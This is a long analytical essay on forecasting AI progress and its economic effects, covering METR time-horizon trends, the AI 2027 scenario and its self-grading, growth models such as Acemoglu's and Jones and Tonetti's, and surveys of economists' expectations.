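The largest question is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that can't be scored automatically. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an expert who already knows the project would be much faster. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers.

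Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at about the same rate as on the cleaner ones. This suggests that the curve overstates the length of the real-world tasks that models can do, but has the right slope.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes the slope of METR's trend by comparing METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on their internal work. He estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend between June and October.

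Naam had no METR readings for these models, so he inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. He also lists the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If the 133-fold gap is real, it equals about seven doublings, or two years at the current rate. A constant gap would mean that real work follows the METR curve two years late, so forecasts based on the curve would need only a delay. No fixed delay would correct them if the gap keeps growing, and four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it will.

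Other evidence supports a gap. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

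### From a curve to a scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a story about the AI industry with specific dates and figures for benchmark scores, revenue and compute. Its main authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster.

AI 2027 first extends the time-horizon curve until AI can do all the work of a leading company's programmers, which happens around the start of 2027 in the scenario. It then projects how much compute the leading company would have for training models and running copies of them. Finally, it assumes that automated programmers would speed up AI research, so that each generation of AI would help build the next one sooner. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, far beyond the best humans, by the end of 2027.

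The scenario was a modal forecast, meaning it described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates were later, which can happen because delays can be very long but AI can't arrive before today. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (an AI that outdoes the best human programmers) was 2030, and the group's timeline model gave December 2028.

### The critique of the timeline model

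The best-known critique of AI 2027's timeline model came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and physicist. The model gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. titotal argued that neither the data nor the theory justified this shape, and that the model did not produce the curve in a graph its authors had shared.

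The shape of the curve matters because it can determine the forecast regardless of what today's AI can do. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months, which adds up to 40 months even if there are infinitely many of them. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in 40 months whether today's AI can manage one-minute tasks or ten-hour ones. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this happens in 80 months. The data available in 2025 were not enough to tell 5% from 10%.

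One argument for the superexponential shape is that a sufficiently general AI would have no upper limit on the length of task it could do, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. Kwa and colleagues accept that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, but this doesn't establish when that would happen. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its measurements up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

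An error in AI 2027's graph helped make the critics seem right in August 2025. METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes that month, and a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion, noted that the graph's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later admitted the error in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on the 80% horizon was 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had drawn, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model they had meant to draw. Todd reports that AI reached three hours in April 2026, so even the mistaken curve was only several months too early.

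The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and revised it again in August 2026. In the August update, the group concedes that the old method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation of coding, and people who disagree about the curve's superexponential shape get very different dates. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

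Their simplest version of this has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2x, that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to 20x. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. But the starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, a figure from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. From there, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes almost nine doublings and puts the date in 2030.

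The group also extrapolated revenue, and was encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he was "struck" by this. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods and used the same underlying model. They acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

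### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in February 2026. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%. They raised this to about 75% in July, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method used.

In the scenario, full automation of coding comes about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. These dates assume that the pace holds, but the group expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

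The averages are less precise than they look. The February figure of about 65% came from averaging within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, so the choice of method changed the result as much as five months of new data did.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
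| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Best Chinese company's lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI labs and compute | Mid-2026 | Has not happened |

AI 2027 predicted faster progress on coding benchmarks in 2025 than occurred. Its revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low by a factor of 1.7, with Anthropic rather than OpenAI in the lead, as Todd points out. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the technical side of the scenario has no obvious blind spot.

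The scenario may even have placed one important development, the acceleration of AI research, too late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads this as several months ahead of AI 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

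The scenario's clearest failure is its forecast about China. The AI Futures Project accepts that the section on China "waking up" in mid-2026 was wrong. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another, as Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had made a similar mistake before. In 2021 he spent a weekend writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. OpenAI hired him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader in 2025 who did not know when the story was written could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

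Its technical predictions, made before ChatGPT existed, mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He expected companies to earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and the largest run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that shifted people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological zones, such as a Christian one. Propaganda grew, but less than he had feared, and the internet did not divide in this way. He has said he was probably just wrong about persuasion.

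Nardo's list of these hits and misses draws on Kokotajlo's own review and an independent evaluation. Kokotajlo's is only one forecaster's record, and he may have been lucky on the technical side. But he was predicting 2026 from 2021, and few forecasters had made such detailed predictions.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra changed methods too. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and that she raised this a bit in case the recent, faster trend was real. A few weeks after her forecast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March she thought the forecast was clearly too conservative. By November the year's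 best estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, was about 40 hours, which matched her 80th percentile.

She also made ten predictions about specific tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also proved enough new theorems that she considered her 20% prediction about publishable mathematics beaten "in spirit". No AI had organised a wedding, and she was unsure whether one could organise a child's birthday party.

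A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect five of these ten to come true by December (four of the easy ones and one of the hard ones). About four had by mid-August, which is somewhat ahead of schedule and fits her estimate that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The differences between areas are more striking. Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, was far ahead of her forecasts, while logistics, which depends on caterers, guests and changes of plan, was not.

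### Three recurring errors

First, in both 2021 and 2025, Kokotajlo expected political actors to respond to AI sooner and more forcefully than they did. Nothing in his method corrected this, because benchmark curves contain no information about what a government will do. Nardo says the AI Futures Project treats political response as an exogenous variable, one set outside the model.

In August 2026 the group said explicitly that its dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of its members had already been assuming this, although its documents implied otherwise. The new condition is clearer, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, since a date could be missed because the model was wrong or because a law slowed development. It also leaves out the forecasters' own influence. A slowdown in AI development became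 front-page news in the United States in summer 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian credit the time-horizon plot with helping to build support for one.

Trend extrapolators are also slow to recognise a change of slope. Kwa and colleagues suspected in March 2025 that the trend had sped up, but used the slower rate for their main forecast. Todd used a rate midway between the two in 2025, and in January 2026 Cotra added only a few hours to the old trend. All of them underestimated progress because they expected the rate to drift back towards its long-run average.

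The assumption was sensible because a new slope is hard to detect. After six months, a seven-month doubling time gives 1.8-fold growth and a four-month one gives 2.8-fold, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for any one model. From o3 to GPT-5, between April and August 2025, METR's horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes, a doubling time of about six and a half months. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the doubling time was about two and a half months. Someone relying on the latest interval would have concluded first that progress was back on its old trend, and then that it was nearly three times as fast. METR also changed its task set between the GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 measurements.

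A forecaster who relies on the curve alone would also learn of a slowdown only after it had happened. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on compute could slow the trend. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential one. Small differences in the data therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

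The third error is to treat measurable tasks as representative of work that can't be measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up since 2024 on several measures, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Benchmarks also need tasks with this kind of automatic check, so the tasks AI learns fastest are also the ones forecasters are most able to plot. More careful statistics on the same tasks would not remove this bias.

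### The record against the critics

Despite these errors, people who extended the curves have predicted capabilities better than most people who distrusted them. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but by Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

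Extrapolation didn't predict this either. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries. His forecasts were much closer for quantities he could plot. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October that was on track.

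The critics' best objection is that good benchmark results would not carry over to real work, and evidence from METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI partly supports it. The critics were wrong more often about the curves themselves. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

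## Growth economics: from a 0.66% productivity gain to explosive growth

Knowing exactly how long a task AI will be able to complete in 2030 would not be enough to predict AI's effect on output, wages and jobs. Economists and AI researchers have published forecasts for the coming decade in which AI adds anywhere from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points a year to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, almost as much as the world now produces in a decade.

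### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes in a competitive economy. There a task counts in proportion to its share of costs, however it fits together with the other tasks. So:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu took both terms from existing studies, and *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the main inputs. AI could help with about 20% of American work tasks, and companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost. Labour is a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

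- Share of tasks: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- Cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

A 0.66% productivity gain over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu argued that even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from easy tasks. AI learns quickly when there is a clear measure of success, as in transcribing a recording, but there is no such measure when a doctor is working out the cause of a cough. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his ten-year estimate to less than 0.53%.

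Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it was around 2023. The 20% came from raters who judged which tasks a model like GPT-4 could help a worker finish in half the time. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% came from experiments with early language models. He used these numbers for a forecast that runs to about 2034, but AI can already finish software tasks that take a person a week.

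### Similar reasoning, larger answers

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 points a year for ten years. Using a database of more than 900 occupations, they marked 13 of its 39 work activities as ones AI could do and concluded that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. Their forecast also implies much larger savings per task than his, since it attributes a 15% gain over the decade to that quarter of the work.

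Part of the difference comes from what the forecasts measure. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it rises by more than TFP because companies also buy more equipment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to convert them. Acemoglu's 0.66% then becomes about 1%, compared with Goldman Sachs's 15%.

Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median gain of 0.68 points of TFP a year, ten times his result. They also estimated that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom around 2000.

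Because the inputs multiply, moderate disagreements about them can produce a tenfold gap. Doubling all three of the tasks AI can help with, the fraction worth automating and the saving on each would raise Acemoglu's estimate eightfold, to 5.3%.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points (TFP) | 4.6% of tasks, 14% saving |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 points | 10% of GDP affected, labour savings rising from 25% towards 40% |
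| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points (TFP) | 30% saving, with effects passing between industries |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68 to 1.3 points | Acemoglu's formula with new inputs, or past technologies |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points (labour productivity) | Up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Total growth of about 18% | AI can do every task within 20 years |

Several of the low forecasts are less independent than they look. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe (0.2 points a year) uses almost exactly Acemoglu's exposure, adoption and saving figures. A European Central Bank estimate of 0.3 points uses his framework, and the Penn Wharton model still used his 23% adoption figure in September 2025. If that figure is too low, averaging these forecasts will not correct the error.

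Cunningham's full list has fourteen forecasts. Most economists on it expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* predicted that economists would call a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high, and that AI people would call it insanely low. The split between professions has exceptions. Anton Korinek is an economist, and growth reaches 18% in his baseline scenario for human-level AI. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI model that produces 30%, says he doesn't personally expect growth like that in the next ten years.

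### What happens when some tasks become free

The main economic argument against very fast growth is that tasks depend on one another. Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work, five of them spent on bookkeeping, and every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes bookkeeping free, those five hours can move to the other tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.05), or 5.3%. Apart from the compounding, this matches what Acemoglu's formula gives for 5% of tasks and a saving of 100%. The gain happens only once, and further improvements to bookkeeping add nothing because nobody needs more of it.

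Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. The economist Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber O-ring seals had gone stiff in the cold (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Improving any other part of the shuttle would not have saved it. Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the same example in 1993.

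Real tasks can replace one another to some degree. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily. At zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions. At one or above, no task is essential, so an unlimited supply of one would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the gain from making tasks with a cost share of s unlimited:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

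With s at 5% and σ at 0.5, the gain is again 5.3%. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it is 2.2%. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so by this formula unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 18%.

These gains seem tiny partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed. The people and equipment that used to do the cognitive work would eventually do other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, output would rise by nearly 80%, or about 6% a year over a decade, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. So the 18% is better read as AI's direct contribution, before anybody changes jobs.

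The case for a low σ rests mostly on computers. Jones points out that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer does almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. But AI is now learning to decide what to compute.

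### Ordinary and runaway growth from one model

Jones and Tonetti then ask what happens as the set of automated tasks keeps growing. In their model, companies switch a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The switch brings no immediate gain because the costs are equal at that moment. The gain comes later, as machines improve at the task faster than people would. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened.

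To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the decades. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

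Automation also speeds up research in the model, which improves machines and leads to more automation. Whether this loop dies down or explodes depends on a feedback number that they approximate as:

feedback = (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

Here 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgment. The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 3% is the starting growth rate of total GDP, and 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − σ). Below one, growth speeds up but eventually settles, while above one it keeps accelerating until the model gives infinite income on a particular date, a sign that the model no longer describes anything real.

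Private business as a whole has an automation rate of 1.7% a year and a feedback of just under one, compared with 4% and about two for the computer industry. Modeling the whole economy with each set of numbers gives very different results.

| | Like past private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
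| Growth of GDP per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Under the simplified formula, private business would be exactly at the threshold with an automation rate of 1.75%, and nobody can measure automation precisely enough to tell 1.7% from 1.75%. This imprecision matters less than it seems, because growth in an economy just above the threshold would take centuries to explode. Even in the computer-industry version, which is far above the threshold, it takes about 40 years. It would take about 23 years if the feedback worked at full strength from the start, but the tasks done by humans slow it down.

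Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to roughly 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest these tasks might include calming a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten or rewiring an old building. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the cautious version, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

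Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, and they still get 18% growth. They rank tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty, and AI can do harder tasks as computing power grows. In their baseline for human-level AI, it can do all of them within 20 years. Weak links slow growth only while some remain, so the disagreement is mainly about when, if ever, AI will be able to do the last tasks.

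Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but expects them to be things like energy and to include very little human labour. The blogger thinks ordinary engineering will solve most of the problems with robots, and that tasks like dementia care aren't needed to expand industry. That seems right about the output of chips, robots and power stations, but less convincing about GDP, which weights each product by what people pay for it. If factories made goods almost free while care stayed expensive, care would take up a growing share of spending and measured growth would slow. William Baumol described this effect decades ago, and health care and education have followed the pattern.

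### What the surveyed economists expect

Published models show what is possible under particular assumptions, which is different from what their makers believe. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those who did not, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

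The economists gave slow progress by 2030 a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Rapid progress meant that AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected GDP to grow only 3.3% a year over 2025 to 2029 and 3.5% over 2045 to 2049. Without assuming a scenario, they expected 2.5% in both periods. AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3% under rapid progress. No group's forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some theorists discuss.

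The economists' main reason was that they expected a delay, because electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to show up in productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their job forecasts fit the weak-link argument. In the rapid scenario, they expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the workforce in 2025 to 57% by 2050, as people moved to work that machines did badly.

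On software at least, the 39% that the economists gave to slow progress proved too high within a year. The slow scenario had AI able to do half of one-day programming jobs, and METR's figures suggest AI has already passed that level. In the moderate scenario for 2030, AI could do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. By November 2026, METR's best estimate was that AI could complete half of the software tasks of that length. The comparison isn't exact, since the scenarios also covered robots, creative work and reliability.

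### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham concluded from the published forecasts that people disagree about AI but largely agree about the economics, so two forecasters who accepted the same rate of AI progress would make similar growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in economists' forecasts, the total spread of outcomes they considered possible.

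Economists' disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for 0.3% of the variance in their forecasts of GDP growth to 2030, while their disagreement about growth given the same AI progress accounted for 16.1%. Almost all the rest, roughly 80% of the total, came from each economist's own uncertainty. The gap between the two kinds of disagreement was wider for labour force participation in 2050, where differing views of the economy made up about 40% of the variance and differing views of AI made up 0.2%.

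This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim for these economists, but it probably exaggerates how much they disagree about economics. The researchers had full ranges of forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one category. If one economist expected slow progress and another moderate, that counted as a disagreement about economics. Respondents could also picture different things when they imagined rapid progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it was small, since most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robots.

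The two findings are also about different people. The survey included few of the insiders who expect AI to do nearly everything soon, and in its rapid scenario AI did only "most" tasks. In a weak-link model, the gap between most tasks and all tasks matters most. An economist who expects 3.5% growth if AI does most tasks and 20% if it does all of them therefore contradicts neither Karger nor Cunningham.

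Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree largely because economists treat weak links as a serious limit on growth. He cites the original version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100, whereas AI company leaders talk in terms of years.

### The score so far

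The survey gives a baseline for each forecast, which makes it possible to see where the economy stood as AI began to spread.

| | Latest | Economists' forecast for 2030 | Same, with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% (2021–25) | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth, five-year average | 1.0% (2021–25) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 3.2% |
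| Labour force participation | 62% (February 2026) | 61% | 59% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52% |

So far, the economists' forecasts have held up better. Growth remains close to the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and labour force participation is falling about as fast as an ageing population would suggest. If AI were already adding the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs forecast, everything else would have contributed only 0.4 points of the 1.9% growth in labour productivity, which is hard to believe. But the Goldman forecast, by Briggs and Kodnani, covers the ten years after companies have adopted AI widely, and they say booms of this kind typically begin about 20 years after a breakthrough. Because they give no start date, their forecast is very hard to prove wrong.

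Employment data are more mixed. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have lost ground, but pay in those occupations has risen, perhaps because companies were keeping fewer and more experienced people. Employment in the most exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there have not fallen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists expect 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid progress, so this is one of the few disagreements that data will clearly resolve before long.

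Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version is the only explosive path with a growth rate for today. It starts in 2020 with GDP per person growing 4.2% a year, but actual growth was about half that. Jones and Tonetti offered it as an extreme case, so the miss doesn't discredit their work, but it shows that the whole economy has not behaved like the computer industry.

William Nordhaus proposed a more general test in 2021. If a growth explosion is approaching, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both be rising. He found little evidence of either, as Cunningham (2025) notes in *The Curve*. The capital share is a less clear signal than the growth rate. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before generative AI existed. In their central case, it then stays roughly level while growth accelerates, so a flat capital share wouldn't rule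 out an acceleration.

### The blind spots

Acemoglu's mistake was to assume, in a forecast of the next decade, that AI would stay at its 2023 level. Changing that assumption changes the result substantially. Suppose AI could help with half of all tasks, companies found half of those worth automating, and the labour saving was 40%, the level Penn Wharton expects in later decades. The productivity gain would then be about 5%, roughly eight times Acemoglu's estimate. Institutions that borrowed his inputs made the same mistake in 2025, after AI had improved enormously.

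Spending on AI also suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. His 0.66% gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the mid-2030s, based on the size of the American economy in 2025. By July 2026, customers were already paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year. Many of those customers are consumers or live abroad, and their payments measure what they spend rather than what they save. Still, businesses that spend this much usually expect larger savings.

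However, updating the inputs to Acemoglu's method raises its estimate only to about half a percentage point a year. The method yields a one-off gain because it has no feedback loop in which AI speeds up the search for new ideas, and a forecast of double-digit growth requires one.

The economists in Karger's survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but still forecast growth within half a point of the historical rate. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stuck too closely to the historical data on the survey screen. Relying on the 2% rate has served economists well, since electricity, cars and computers didn't change it much. It would mislead them only if AI, unlike those technologies, does research as well as production. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future*, the journal version of his essay, reviews the same 150 years of growth and calls an acceleration "distinctly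 possible".

The explosive-growth camp makes the opposite mistake and underrates bottlenecks. Its more careful members, such as Korinek and Suh, include bottlenecks but assume that AI removes the last ones on schedule. Changing this one assumption is enough to remove the explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's model, leaving 3% of tasks to people turns infinite income into growth that ends up slower than today's. A growth forecast based on the improvement in computer chips would also have been far too high, since the boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth. But most of the camp's forecasts are for the 2030s or later, so there is still little evidence that it is repeating this error.

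Neither side has been refuted yet. An effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is much smaller than the normal swings in productivity statistics, so no single year could confirm or contradict it. The explosive forecasts are about a time when AI can do almost everything, and progress towards that has been faster than even the optimists expected. In the podcast about 2040, one speaker said it would be no great surprise if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, within five years. AI helped produce a proof in November 2026.

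AI Frontiers wrote in May 2026 that the sceptics were winning "on points", but perhaps only for now, and suggested what to watch. If AI handles only easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' and electricians' hold up. If it is starting to handle hard ones too, pay gaps between occupations should narrow faster than retraining could explain. If AI is automating research, results should start to grow with spending on computing power rather than with the number of scientists. As of May, American patents per researcher had not jumped and drug approvals were no faster. Mathematics has advanced a lot since then, but proofs, unlike new drugs, don't need factories, clinical trials or regulators' approval.

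## Sociotechnical forecasts: AI as Normal Technology

Growth economists represent bottlenecks as a share of tasks or an elasticity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to explain what the bottlenecks are and why clearing them should take decades. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, not because they think it is minor.

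Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the future in "AI as Normal Technology" as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so it is harder to score than a forecast of a date or a growth rate. According to their newsletter, when members of the AI Futures Project asked them about 2027, they answered that it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They won't describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. But they did make a few claims that events can contradict, and the two clearest are about what AI will not do better than people.

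### Why the later stages are slow

"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological progress into four stages (invention, products, adoption and diffusion), of which only the first happens mainly in the laboratory. Turning a method into a product is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because safety limits how far each round can go beyond the last. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every industry, or even in every firm.

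Adoption is slower still in high-stakes uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. There are good reasons for this caution. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

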